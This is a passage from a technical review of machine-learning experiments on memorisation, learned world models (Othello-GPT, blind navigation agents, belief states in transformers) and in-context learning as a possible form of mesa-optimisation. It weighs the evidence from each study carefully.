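Even at the highest of these figures, a modern language model's capacity is small compared with its training data. Morris and colleagues cite a model with 8 billion parameters that trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens. At 0.8 bits per parameter, it could store one bit for every 2,300 tokens. A model like this can't store its training text as a list, whereas the maze network discussed earlier had a million parameters and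 only 10,000 turns to remember.

Morris and colleagues then used real text, where general patterns do help. They counted information about a passage as memorised only if a reference model, trained on much more text, could not predict it. The models memorised passages when the dataset was small, but once the data exceeded their capacity, they memorised less of each passage and predicted new text better. Error on new text was highest when the size of the dataset was close to the model's capacity, and fell rapidly as the dataset grew further. With enough data, the models completed passages from their training text about as often as passages they had never seen, so their successes came from general knowledge of the language. One explanation the researchers offer is that a model with no room left for separate passages has to share information between them.

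This is good evidence that limited parameters can push a network from storing cases towards learning regularities, which both halves of Wentworth's comparison depend on. It doesn't show what kind of regularity the network learns. Grammar, common phrases and rules of thumb all save space, and so might a model of the events a text describes or a search procedure.

A tight limit on the number of parameters can also be counterproductive. Of the three OLMo2 models, only the smallest had activations that failed to approach the optimal trade-off. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain number of parameters before it can compress data of a given complexity. Hubinger and colleagues similarly noted that some networks may be too small to implement much search.

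### Simple functions in networks with room to spare

A network that could memorise its whole training set may still learn a general rule, because gradient descent favours some of the weights that fit the data over others. Suppose a network outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has to output 2 when both inputs are 1. Any weights that add up to 2 fit, including 10 and −8. Because the two inputs are equal, each step of gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount. If both start at zero, they end at 1 and 1, the solution with the smallest sum of squares. On a new input such as (1, 0), this solution outputs 1, whereas weights of 10 and −8 would output 10.

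This helps to explain a pattern in linear networks that Saxe and colleagues report from earlier work by Advani and Saxe: overfitting is worst when the number of training examples equals the number of inputs, and it lessens with more examples or fewer. When the numbers are equal, typically only one setting of the weights fits all the examples, including their noise, and those weights may be large. With fewer examples, many settings fit, and training that starts from small weights tends to reach one whose weights are still fairly small.

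It is well established that large networks often generalise despite having room to memorise. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's networks did so without any explicit penalty on their weights. It is much less clear what kind of solution training favours. In the linear case it favours small weights, but Vendrov pointed out that small weights are not the same as a short description. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reviews separate evidence that the activations of image networks vary along fewer dimensions in later layers, and that networks with fewer dimensions near the end generalise better. However, activations that vary along few dimensions don't imply a short program either.

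The experiments on text also suggest that any such preference can be weak. The models of Morris and colleagues mostly memorised when they had spare capacity, and for the larger datasets their predictions of new text began to improve only after that capacity ran out. The comparison is imperfect because the small datasets also contained less to learn. Still, these results give no evidence that favours search over other compact solutions.

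### A genome for artificial networks

The limit on the weights is severe in the human brain. According to *Lost in translation*, the human genome could hold at most about 6 billion bits, even if every position in it mattered to the brain. A common estimate, which allows only one bit per synapse, puts the brain's connections at birth at about 100 trillion bits, some 17,000 times as much. This is the information funnel that Hubinger and his co-authors had in mind. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) used artificial networks to study how a brain built from so short a description can support elaborate behaviour soon after birth, such as web-building in spiders.

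In their method, a small network acts as the genome. It takes the labels of a sending and a receiving neuron and outputs the weight of the connection between them. Applying it to every pair of neurons generates the weights of a much larger network. For example, connecting 1,000 neurons to another 1,000 takes a million weights. Each neuron's label needs ten binary digits, so the small network needs 20 inputs. With 50 neurons in its middle layer and one output, it has 1,101 parameters, about 900 times fewer than the network it generates. It can't set a million weights independently, so it has to generate them by a rule that relates weights to labels.

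Shuvaev and colleagues compressed several standard architectures by several orders of magnitude in this way. Before any training of its own, the generated network could perform almost as well as a fully trained one. The compressed description also helped networks learn new tasks and adapt to new datasets, but only on complex problems.

Good performance before training shows that the small network contains information about the task, since otherwise it could not generate weights that solve it. This is much weaker than having a world model in the strongest sense, which requires internal variables that track the state of an environment and affect what the system does. An image classifier can work well without such variables by using a fixed set of visual features. Better transfer suggests that compression kept features useful beyond the original task, but these could be ordinary visual features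 such as edges and textures.

Neither result shows a learned optimiser. A generated network can produce the right answer in one pass without comparing alternatives, and when it adapts to a new task, the experimenters' training algorithm does the optimising. To test whether a bottleneck favours learned optimisers, an experiment would have to let the compressed network discover the learning procedure instead of supplying it.

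## Experiments on learned world models

To show that a limit on information caused a trained network to form a world model, an experiment has to vary the limit and compare the results. Few experiments do this, and finding a world model in the network does not establish what caused it. The studies also support different senses of "world model". Some show only that a model could be extracted from the system, while others show that the system stores and uses one.

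### Hiding observations at random

In *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019) varied how often an agent could observe its environment. At each time step, the agent saw the real environment with probability p, the peek probability. Otherwise, it received an observation that a second network generated from the previous observation (real or generated) and the agent's last action. The agent had no way to tell real observations from generated ones. At p = 10%, an average of nine generated observations came between real ones, so errors could build up until the next real observation corrected them.

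The researchers called this method observational dropout. They trained both networks together only to maximise the agent's reward, and did not directly reward the second network for accurate predictions. The second network would therefore learn to predict the environment only if doing so helped the agent earn reward.

In the main task, the agent moves a cart to swing a hanging pole upright and balance it. Agents still solved this at p = 10%, and about half the time at p = 5%. To test what the second network had learned, Freeman and his co-authors trained new agents entirely on its generated observations, then tested them on the real cart. Second networks trained with p at about 3 to 5% could produce agents that swung the real pole up and balanced it briefly. When the original agent could peek often, it did not need the second network, and that network never learned the dynamics.

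The learned models were inaccurate in places. In one, the pole came to rest at a tilt. Accuracy matters little near the upright position, because an occasional real observation is enough to correct the balance. Freeman and colleagues note that a controller designed for a pole with randomly chosen equations of motion would often balance the real one. The agent needs good predictions mainly for the swing.

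Even so, these models were better for training new agents than a network of the same size trained explicitly to predict the next observation. The advantage disappeared when the explicit predictor was ten times wider. A small network may do better if it uses its capacity only for what the task requires.

Too tight a limit can also keep networks from learning useful features. In a car-racing game, agents drove well with 70% of the frames hidden. To test whether the second network had learned useful features, the researchers froze it and trained a simple linear controller on its hidden-layer activity. These controllers scored highest on average when the network had been trained with p at about 40%. With p close to zero, the agent saw almost nothing of the track, so neither network could learn much.

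Hiding observations from the agent created pressure to learn a useful code, but the architecture affected whether anyone could recognise that code as a model. In a third task, an agent collected apples and avoided fires on a grid. An accurate model would predict that when the agent moves right, everything in its view shifts one cell to the left. A convolutional network, which applies the same weights across the whole view, typically learned this shift for some directions. In one case it learned the shift only for moves right and down, which was enough for the task. A fully connected network had almost nine times as many parameters (10,650 against 1,201) and could have represented the shift more accurately, but it learned transitions that the researchers could not interpret. Its agents still scored almost as well.

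This is the clearest case of a limit causing a world model, because the model appeared when observations were scarce and not when they were plentiful. The agent also used the model by acting on the observations it generated. But the designers had supplied a separate network that took in an observation and an action and returned an observation. The limit determined what that network learned, and the experiment doesn't show that a limit would produce such a network if the designers hadn't supplied one. The experiment also restricted what the agent saw, whereas Wentworth's theorem depends on a penalty for storing information.

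### Navigating without sight

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained agents that had no separate component for a world model. Each agent was a recurrent network moving through a simulated copy of a real house. It received the coordinates of a goal and its own position and heading relative to where it started, but no images and no signal when it hit a wall. It could move forward 25 centimetres, turn by ten degrees or stop. It earned reward for getting closer to the goal and for stopping within 20 centimetres of it.

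The researchers tested the agents in houses not used in training. They measured path efficiency by dividing the length of the shortest route by the length of the route taken, and counted failures as zero.

| Agent | Reached the goal | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Blind agent | 95.1% | 62.9% |
| Fixed wall-following rule, told whether to turn left or right | 100% | 46.0% |
| Agent with a depth camera, trained on more houses | 94.0% | 83.0% |

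The blind agents needed memory to navigate. They almost never reached the goal when the network could draw on only the latest step, and their performance kept improving until it could draw on about 1,000 steps. But an agent trained in a single house, with the same coordinates every time, learned the shortest routes. It succeeded every time in that house and never in a new one. The weights can hold the layout of a familiar house, so the agent has to store what it discovers along the way only when the house is unfamiliar.

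To find out what the memory contained, Wijmans and colleagues copied one agent's final memory, after it had reached the goal, into a second blind agent that they had trained to use such memories. The second agent then made the same journey with a path efficiency of 85.0%, compared with the first agent's 62.9%. Not all of this gain came from the memory. A second agent that started with an empty memory still reached about 72%, partly because the researchers left out the journeys on which the first agent had failed. Memories produced by an untrained network led along the same route helped no more than an empty memory.

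The transplanted memory was equally useful for the journey back from the goal to the start, so it contained more than a list of turns. The second agent also took shortcuts through space the first had never entered. On journeys where the first agent had been inefficient, the second was on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point on the first agent's path on the way to the goal, and 0.55 metres on the way back. Some of this may reflect what the second agent had learned in training about how houses are laid out.

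The researchers also trained a decoder to draw a floor plan from the memory, for places within 2.5 metres of the agent's route. They scored each plan by dividing the area where it overlapped the true plan by the total area the two covered. Scores averaged 32.5% for trained agents and 12.5% for untrained networks. When an agent had followed one wall of a corridor, the decoder often drew the opposite wall too. The information about the route came from the memory, but the decoder, like the second agent, had learned from many houses that walls tend to run in parallel.

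The memory was also selective. Blind agents often went down a dead end and came back, and these detours took 101 steps on average. A network trained to recover an agent's past positions from its memory made larger errors for positions on detours. This resembles the minimal memory of Wentworth's theorem, but lack of space probably doesn't explain it. An agent had at most 2,000 steps and four actions, so a full list of its actions, with a note of every collision, would take at most 6,000 bits. Its memory was 3,072 numbers, which could nominally hold about 49,000 bits at 16 bits each. More likely, training put no pressure on the agent to keep the detours in a form it could use.

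Wijmans and his co-authors think blindness caused the maps. They suggest that sight offers easier solutions, and that agents learn to build maps only when these are unavailable. Their comparison with sighted agents doesn't settle whether they are right. The memories of trained sighted agents gave slightly worse plans than those of untrained ones by the overlap measure (40.1% against 42.9%), but better plans by accuracy averaged over free and blocked areas (61.8% against 53.1%). The sighted agents also differed from the blind ones in architecture and training houses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sight. A sighted agent might keep a sparser map, such as a list of which rooms connect, and use its camera for the details.

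The blind agents therefore provide good evidence for a stored model that another system can use. They provide weaker evidence that the first agent uses its memory as a map, because nobody changed a wall in the memory to see whether the agent would take a different route. The limit on sensing plausibly caused the map, but this is a conjecture.

### Beliefs in recurrent agents

The theorems on memory concern beliefs about the environment's hidden state, rather than facts about the environment such as the layout of a house. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) estimated the mutual information between the correct belief and the network's hidden state during training. It used environments simple enough for the correct belief to be calculated or approximated at every step.

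In one environment, an agent sees a sign that tells it whether a treasure lies up or down, then walks along a corridor of length 50 to a crossroads, where it must turn toward the treasure. During training, the reward rose together with the mutual information between the network's hidden state and the belief, with a correlation of 0.82. No network with less than 5 bits of mutual information reached the maximum reward. The environment has 102 possible states before the end, so a hidden state could contain at most log₂ 102, or 6.67 bits, about the belief, and the best networks reached about 6.5 bits.

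This seems to be more than the task requires. An agent that can recognise the crossroads needs to remember only one bit, the direction of the treasure. But these networks were trained to estimate how much future reward each action would bring. Later rewards counted for less, so the estimate depended on how far the agent still had to walk. The networks therefore needed to know more to meet the training objective than to behave well. Lambrechts and colleagues make the same general point about this kind of training.

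The correlation was weaker, between 0.53 and 0.60, with a longer corridor, with random movements in the corridor, and on a foggy mountain where the agent could sense only a noisy measure of its altitude. These figures come from comparing networks of several designs at different stages of training. Better networks may be better at everything, including tracking beliefs, so the correlation doesn't show that information about the belief caused the higher reward.

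High mutual information also doesn't show that a network stores a belief, since a complete record of the agent's history would score at least as high. In a final experiment relevant to this, the researchers added variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward, and gave the agent noisy observations of them. During training, the hidden state's information about the relevant belief rose and its information about the irrelevant variables fell, and both trends continued long after the agent had reached the best possible reward.

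The networks therefore discarded some irrelevant information without an explicit penalty on storage, but their memory was far from minimal. With four irrelevant variables in the corridor environment, the hidden state still had more information about those variables than about the agent's situation.

These results support the middle sense of a world model, because someone with the right decoder could extract much of the belief from the hidden state. They do not show whether the network itself uses its hidden state as a belief. The researchers compared designs of recurrent network but did not vary the size of the memory, so the study did not test whether a memory limit causes the network to encode beliefs.

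### Beliefs in transformers

A transformer can attend to its whole input, so it depends less than a recurrent network on a summary of the past. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) found in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* that transformers still represent belief states, the probabilities of the data source's hidden states given the input so far.

One of their examples is a source that repeatedly prints 0, then 1, then a random binary digit. An observer who starts reading at an unknown point gives each of the three steps a probability of 1/3. The first digit read will be the fixed 1 with probability 1/3, or a random digit that happens to be 1 with probability 1/6. If it is a 1, the observer should therefore believe with probability 2/3 that a random digit comes next, and with probability 1/3 that the fixed 0 does.

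If the next digit is 0, the two remaining possibilities are equally likely. Either the cycle has just started and 1 comes next, or the random digit was 0 and the fixed 0 comes next, so the observer gives 0 and 1 equal chances. If the first two digits are instead 0 and 1, the observer knows that a random digit comes next and again gives 0 and 1 equal chances. The observer's beliefs differ between the two cases, although the immediate predictions are the same. The difference affects predictions one step later, because after 0, 1 and the random digit, the observer knows that the next digit is 0.

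For each source, the correct beliefs can be drawn as points, and with three hidden states the points lie in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. In the researchers' main experiment, the source had three hidden states and three symbols, and the points formed an intricate fractal. They trained a small transformer to predict this source's next symbol and then probed it:

1. They ran all possible input sequences through the transformer and recorded 64 numbers for each position in each sequence. These were the final values of the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads and adds to.
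2. For each of those positions, they calculated the correct belief from the symbols up to that point.
3. They fitted a linear formula that turns the 64 numbers into a point in the triangle, as close as possible to the correct belief.
4. They plotted the resulting points and compared them with the predicted fractal.

The two matched closely. A linear formula with 64 inputs is flexible, so the researchers checked whether it could have produced the pattern by itself. The fractal was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually. A formula fitted to 20% of the data worked almost as well on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs so that each belonged to the wrong input, the formula mapped every point to the centre of the triangle.

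They also used a source where, as in the three-step cycle, many different beliefs lead to the same immediate prediction. Distances between the transformer's internal representations matched distances between the beliefs closely (R² = 0.95) and distances between next-symbol predictions poorly (R² = 0.31), where R² is the share of variation in one quantity that another explains. A transformer that represented only its next prediction would have represented such beliefs alike. For this source, the beliefs could be read only from all the layers together, and the last layer could discard distinctions that no longer affected the next symbol.

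Shai and colleagues argue that a transformer benefits from keeping more information than its next prediction requires, because two histories whose consequences differ at any point in the future will eventually require different predictions, and a predictor that treats them as the same will then predict less accurately. This makes next-symbol prediction a rich set of tests in the sense of the performance theorems, provided the sequences are long and varied enough.

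That argument relies on good predictions, not scarce memory, and the transformer had ample room, with 64 numbers to represent three probabilities. The argument also doesn't explain why the representation was linear. A participant in a research competition hand-wrote the weights of a transformer that solves the second task perfectly without representing beliefs linearly, so something about training by gradient descent seems to favour the linear form.

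The result goes beyond that of Lambrechts and colleagues because it identifies how the beliefs are laid out inside the network. It is still not the strongest kind of evidence because, as Shai and colleagues point out, they did not test whether the transformer uses the beliefs to carry out Bayesian updating. Their sources also had only three to five hidden states. For a board game or natural language, a full set of beliefs would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so the transformer could hold only a compressed version. The size of the residual stream might then determine which beliefs the transformer keeps, but experiments on such small sources could not show this.

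### Changing the board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known test of whether a network uses its model involves the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move from lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C4", without giving it the rules or a picture of the board.

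One version of the network was trained on about 112,000 games by expert players, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time after training on the random games, 5.17% after training on the expert games, and 93% before any training. Memorised games can't explain the low error rate, because it was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed from training every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games.

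Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the network's activations whether each square was empty, black or white. The table gives the probes' error rate at the best layer.

| Training of the network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Expert games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe was a small neural network, and a powerful enough probe could compute the board from the moves even if Othello-GPT had not computed it. The first row makes that unlikely here, because the same kind of probe did badly on an untrained network, whose activity also contains information about the moves.

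To see whether the network used this board, the researchers changed it. Suppose that the probe reads a white disc on square E6:

1. They ran the network on the moves so far, up to its fourth layer.
2. They adjusted the activity at the latest move in small steps, each chosen to make the probe's reading of E6 more black, until the probe read the whole board as unchanged except for a black disc on E6.
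3. They let the network compute its next layer, made the same adjustment there, and repeated this up to the last layer. Otherwise the later layers would have partly restored the white disc by drawing on information from earlier moves.
4. They compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. If there were eight such moves, for example, they took the top eight predictions.

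They did this for 1,000 positions. The adjustment reduced the average number of errors in predicting the altered board's legal moves from 2.68 to 0.12, counting both legal moves missed and illegal moves predicted. They repeated the test with 1,000 altered boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have learned the right moves for these boards from a game it had seen, so it must have worked them out from the altered representation.

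This meets most of the criteria that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg later set for a world model, but not their requirement of a simple probe, since linear probes failed. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that a linear probe could read the board if discs were labelled as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. This distinction matters at each move because Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn.

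In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. All seven learned similar features of the board, and Yuan and Søgaard could match these features to the board with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples. This makes it less likely that the original finding was specific to one architecture. Similar features don't show that all seven models use them in the same way. Testing that would require repeating the intervention on each model.

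Othello-GPT is evidence for a world model in the strongest sense, at least of the state of the board. None of these experiments varied an information limit, but the number of parameters may have acted as one. A transformer of Othello-GPT's shape has about 25 million parameters, so at the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, it could memorise about 90 million bits. Even if each move carried only one bit, the 20 million random games would contain about 1.2 billion bits, far more than the network could store. The expert games would take at most about 40 million bits, so they might have fitted. The network trained on random games represented the board more accurately. This fits the view that limited parameters push networks towards general rules, but the random games were also about 180 times as numerous as the expert games and far more varied, and either difference could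 explain the result.

### Good predictions without a coherent map

A network can make excellent predictions and still lack a consistent world model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues studied transformers trained on routes through a city, including taxi rides. Given a starting point and a destination, the network produces a sequence of turns. The usual test is whether its next turn is legal, but passing is weak evidence that the network has learned a map, since many junctions allow the same turns.

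Vafa and his co-authors used two stricter tests based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem from the theory of computation. The first checks whether the network treats two routes that end at the same junction alike, since they should allow exactly the same continuations, however long. The second checks whether it distinguishes routes that end at different junctions, since these should allow different continuations, at least if the continuations are long enough to reveal the difference.

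On the first test, a network trained on random walks scored 100% when the researchers looked only at the next turn, but 50% when they used continuations long enough to distinguish the junctions fully. It often accepted a sequence of turns after one route and rejected it after another route to the same corner, so its answers were not consistent with any single street map.

The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games passed the same tests, but the version trained on expert games did not. Vafa and colleagues also replaced some of each network's moves with other legal moves. The network trained on random games still produced nearly perfect games. The network trained on expert games failed immediately, even though a nonlinear probe could read its board with an error rate below 10%. A probe can therefore succeed on a model that breaks down outside familiar play.

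These failures contradict the theorems under which good performance implies a world model only if the networks' tasks were varied enough for the theorems to apply. The expert games were not. Experts never play most legal moves, so a network can predict their games well without knowing what would happen after a bad move. The detours tested whether the networks knew this.

The random-walk results are harder to explain. A long enough walk eventually uses every street, so by Shai and colleagues' argument any confusion between junctions should eventually produce a wrong prediction. But if confusing two junctions matters for only one prediction in 100,000, a network that confuses them will still have an almost perfect score. *What Capable Agents Must Know* rules out such confusions only when the tests that expose them are common enough and have clear answers. So the network had a rich set of tasks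 in principle, but some of them had very little effect on its score.

A transformer also has no need to save memory by merging two routes that end at the same junction. If it represents them separately, what it learns about the streets ahead from one route may not carry over to the other. It could still pass the test by learning the correct continuations for each route, but this takes more data. A penalty on storage might help by forcing the two routes to share a representation, but Vafa and his co-authors did not test one.

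Their later paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), uses what they call an inductive bias probe, which tests what a network learned in training by looking at how it generalises from a few examples. The researchers repeatedly adapt a trained network to small artificial datasets that are consistent with some model of the world, and examine the functions it learns from them. If the network has learned that model, it should give the same answer for two inputs that represent the same state of the world, whatever the new task is. The probe needs no access to the network's internal activity, so it doesn't show where the network's knowledge is stored.

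In the main example, a network trained on planetary orbits could predict them well, but it did not apply Newton's laws when the researchers adapted it to related problems. Here too, the original task may not have required those laws. A planet that moves around a star under gravity alone follows an ellipse, so a few past positions are enough to work out the rest of its path. Kepler described these ellipses decades before Newton explained them. Knowing the force is necessary for other questions, such as how the orbit would change if a second star came near.

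A network trained only on observed orbits also gets no data on the effects of actions. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, distinguishes passive models, which learn regularities from observation, from models that predict how an environment responds to what an agent does. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* argues that good passive predictions don't determine what would happen under different actions without further assumptions or data from interventions. Freeman and colleagues' second network was not passive, because it received the agent's action as an input. Training an orbit predictor on spacecraft firing their engines might have put more pressure on it to learn about forces.

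## Experiments on learning algorithms that networks acquire in training

Some networks acquire a procedure for learning as well as a world model. For example, a language model given a few English words with their French translations can often translate the next word, although its weights stay the same. This is called in-context learning. It resembles training but happens while the finished network runs, so several teams have asked whether it is a form of mesa-optimisation.

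These experiments mostly use linear regression, where researchers can calculate the best possible answers. The network receives pairs of inputs and outputs that follow a rule y = wx, such as (1, 3) and (2, 6), and then a new input, such as 4. It has to output 12 without being told that w is 3.

### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

Gradient descent would start from a guess for w and adjust it to reduce the squared error on the N examples:

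L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (w xᵢ − yᵢ)².

With a learning rate of η, one step changes w by

Δw = −(η/N) Σ (w xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ.

Starting from w = 0, this gives w = (η/N) Σ yᵢ xᵢ. The prediction for a new input x is then

(η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ x).

An attention layer can compute the same sum. Let each example's key be xᵢ and its value yᵢ, and let the query be x. Standard attention uses the softmax function to turn the matches between the query and keys into positive weights that add to one. Linear attention omits the softmax. It multiplies each value by the product of its key and the query, then sums the results to get Σ yᵢ (xᵢ x). The layer's output weights supply the factor η/N.

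With η = 0.3, gradient descent moves w from 0 to 0.15 × (3 × 1 + 6 × 2) = 2.25, and so predicts 9 for the input 4. The attention layer multiplies the value 3 by 1 × 4 and the value 6 by 2 × 4, adds the results to get 60, and scales this by 0.15, which also gives 9. The layer never calculates 2.25, so its estimate of w exists only in how its output depends on x.

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) introduced this construction, which also works with many inputs and with a nonzero starting guess. The layer also subtracts its new prediction for each example from that example's label. Here, the labels 3 and 6 become 0.75 and 1.5, the parts that w = 2.25 leaves unexplained. A second identical layer fits these remainders, which raises the implicit w to 2.81 and the prediction to 11.25. Each further layer can take another such step.

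### Whether training finds this solution

To test whether training would produce weights that perform a step of gradient descent, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on regression tasks. Each task had ten inputs, ten examples and a new random rule. On 10,000 test tasks, the layer's predictions almost matched those of one gradient step with the best learning rate. After a correction for scale, the average of the trained weights and the weights constructed by hand worked as well as either set alone. The layer and the gradient step also failed in the same way on inputs larger than those in training, because the step size was wrong for them.

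A single linear layer has few good alternatives to a gradient step, which helps explain the match. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that on linear regression data, the one-layer network with the lowest possible loss implements one gradient step. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that a one-layer network trained to predict sequences also learns to implement one gradient step if the sequences' starting points meet a condition. But that step recovers the true distribution of the data only under a stronger condition.

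Deeper networks, which have more freedom, did better than plain gradient descent with the same number of steps. Networks with two and five linear attention layers closely matched a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step to correct for the curvature of the error. Networks with softmax attention matched it less closely.

### Learning from a sequence

In a regression task, the items are marked as inputs or outputs, whereas a language model trains only on predicting the next item. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) therefore trained networks to predict sequences. In the simplest version, each item is a list of numbers, and multiplying it by a matrix and adding a little noise gives the next item. The matrix is fixed within a sequence but chosen at random for each new one, so the weights cannot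 store the answers in advance. In terms of Hubinger and colleagues' toy model, the number of situations is practically unlimited, but one general method works for all of them.

The network has to estimate the matrix from the part of the sequence it has already seen. Call the items s₁, s₂ and so on, and the estimate Φ. The proposed inner objective is the squared error on all consecutive pairs so far:

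L(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖sₖ₊₁ − Φ sₖ‖².

In the proposed mechanism, the first layer copies each item's predecessor into that item's token, which creates input-output pairs. Later layers can then take gradient steps on those pairs and improve the step size. In the example with one weight, a learning rate of 0.4 would have reached w = 3 in one step, because 0.4 is the reciprocal of the mean squared input, 2.5. With many inputs, an inverse matrix replaces this reciprocal. The paper proves that a stack of linear attention layers can approximate the inverse increasingly closely, after which a single step gives the best linear fit under a penalty on large coefficients.

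Single-layer networks again implemented one gradient step almost exactly. In deeper linear networks, the trained weights were so regular that 16 numbers could replace the 3,200 parameters of each attention head with almost no loss of accuracy. These numbers were still hard to interpret, so the researchers used probes. The probes recovered both the next item and the inputs corrected by the inverse matrix more accurately in later layers, as one would expect if the network improved its fit and its step sizes together.

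The researchers found the same pattern in standard transformers with softmax attention. They could read the previous item almost perfectly from the first layer's output. As sequences grew longer, the errors of networks with three and seven layers fell almost exactly as they did for three and seven steps of the proposed algorithm. The researchers had tuned the algorithm for accuracy, not to imitate the networks, so the agreement is more convincing. They also designed an attention layer that solves the least-squares problem exactly, and a two-layer network containing it outperformed the seven-layer transformers. This shows that least squares suits these tasks, but it is weaker evidence about what ordinary transformers do.

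The researchers gave the trained networks regression tasks in the form x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on. Predictions improved with more examples but stayed worse than they could have been. The first layer paired every item with its predecessor, so it paired x₁ with y₁ but also y₁ with x₂, which are unrelated. Ten examples gave ten valid pairs and nine spurious ones. A least-squares program that used the same pairs had a similar error curve, including a brief rise at the start. Adding a specially trained token between examples improved predictions considerably. The networks had acquired an objective that suited their training sequences and applied it to a task it only partly fitted, which is a small, harmless version of the mismatch that concerns inner alignment researchers.

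The experiments also covered sequences with hidden variables and nonlinear rules, but all the data were synthetic and far simpler than language. Successful probes also don't prove that the network uses the information they decode. Von Oswald and colleagues present the result as a concrete toy model of mesa-optimisation and say that more work is needed to find out whether it occurs outside such controlled settings.

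### The objection from pretrained language models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) object in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that these results don't carry over to language models trained on ordinary text. Some weights can make a transformer perform gradient descent on a chosen family of tasks, but training on text may not produce such weights.

Their main argument is that the order of the examples affects a language model's predictions but makes no difference to ordinary gradient descent, which averages the error over a batch. They gave LLaMA-7B, an open language model, the same eight examples of news classification in ten different orders. Its predictions varied more than those of copies trained on the examples by versions of gradient descent that do depend on order.

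Shen and his co-authors also compared in-context learning with fine-tuning, in which gradient descent changes the model's weights. On four text-classification datasets, they gave the model between one and eight examples in its input, then fine-tuned it on the same examples. In-context learning was usually more accurate, and the two methods favoured different next words. After fine-tuning on eight examples, the model classified 42% of news items correctly. It needed 512 examples to reach 69%. They suggest that a language model may use the examples in its input to recognise a task and then draw on what it already knows about that task.

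A further objection is that the 2022 construction needs key and query matrices in which more than 99.99% of the entries are zero, whereas LLaMA's have far fewer values near zero. This objection is weaker than it sounds because only certain products of the matrices have to match the construction, as von Oswald and colleagues had already noted, and matrices with few zeros can have the same products. Shen and his co-authors have a stronger objection, which is that the factor η/N suits only one number of examples. If the worked example listed each pair twice, the sum would double and the implicit w would rise to 4.5, past the correct value of 3.

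The evidence on order rules out an exact match with ordinary gradient descent, but leaves open whether language models contain some other kind of learned optimiser. In a language model, each token can attend only to earlier ones, and von Oswald and colleagues found in their 2023 paper that this restriction makes even a stack of the simple layers differ from ordinary gradient descent. The comparison with fine-tuning is also indirect, because fine-tuning changes LLaMA's own weights, whereas the proposed inner optimiser fits a much smaller model that exists only in the network's activity. Shen and colleagues tried updating parts of single layers to allow for this, but acknowledge that they could not search all the possible inner models and that a universal equivalence may be too strong a hypothesis. The 2022 paper predicted that its mechanism would explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

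### Raising the number of training tasks

The networks above were given a new task in every sequence, so they had to learn in context. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied when a network will learn in context if it could memorise the training tasks instead. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, they trained transformers on a fixed number of regression tasks and varied that number between runs. Each task was defined by eight random coefficients, and the network saw up to 16 noisy examples of it in each sequence.

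The experiments compared the networks with two ideal predictors. The first, a memorising predictor, assumes that the current task is one of the training tasks and weights each by how well it fits the examples. The second, ridge regression, allows any coefficients but treats large ones as less likely. Suppose there is a single coefficient w, which was 1 or 3 in the training tasks and is 5 in the new task. After the pairs (1, 5) and (2, 10), the memorising predictor still answers as if w were 3. With the noise level used in these experiments, ridge regression estimates w as 25/(5 + 0.25), or about 4.76.

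The larger of the two main networks had eight layers and was trained on 128 million sequences. With up to about 64 tasks, it behaved like the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. The researchers then doubled and quadrupled the number of sequences per task. This made the network more like the memorising predictor below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and more like ridge regression above it, although memorising would have given a lower training loss there. At 32,768 tasks, the original run already included about 3,900 sequences per task, so the network's failure to memorise was not simply due to too little data on each task.

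This is the closest experimental counterpart to raising N, the number of kinds of situation, in the toy model. It agrees with the prediction that a general method is favoured once there are enough situations. The threshold rose only moderately with task difficulty, to roughly 32,768 with 16 coefficients and 65,536 with 32.

The experiment also varied the network's capacity. A smaller network, with four narrower layers, switched to the general method between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and making it wider or deeper raised this threshold. This supports the view that a tight limit on parameters favours general rules. A stronger penalty on large weights also lowered the threshold, but it reduced accuracy somewhat.

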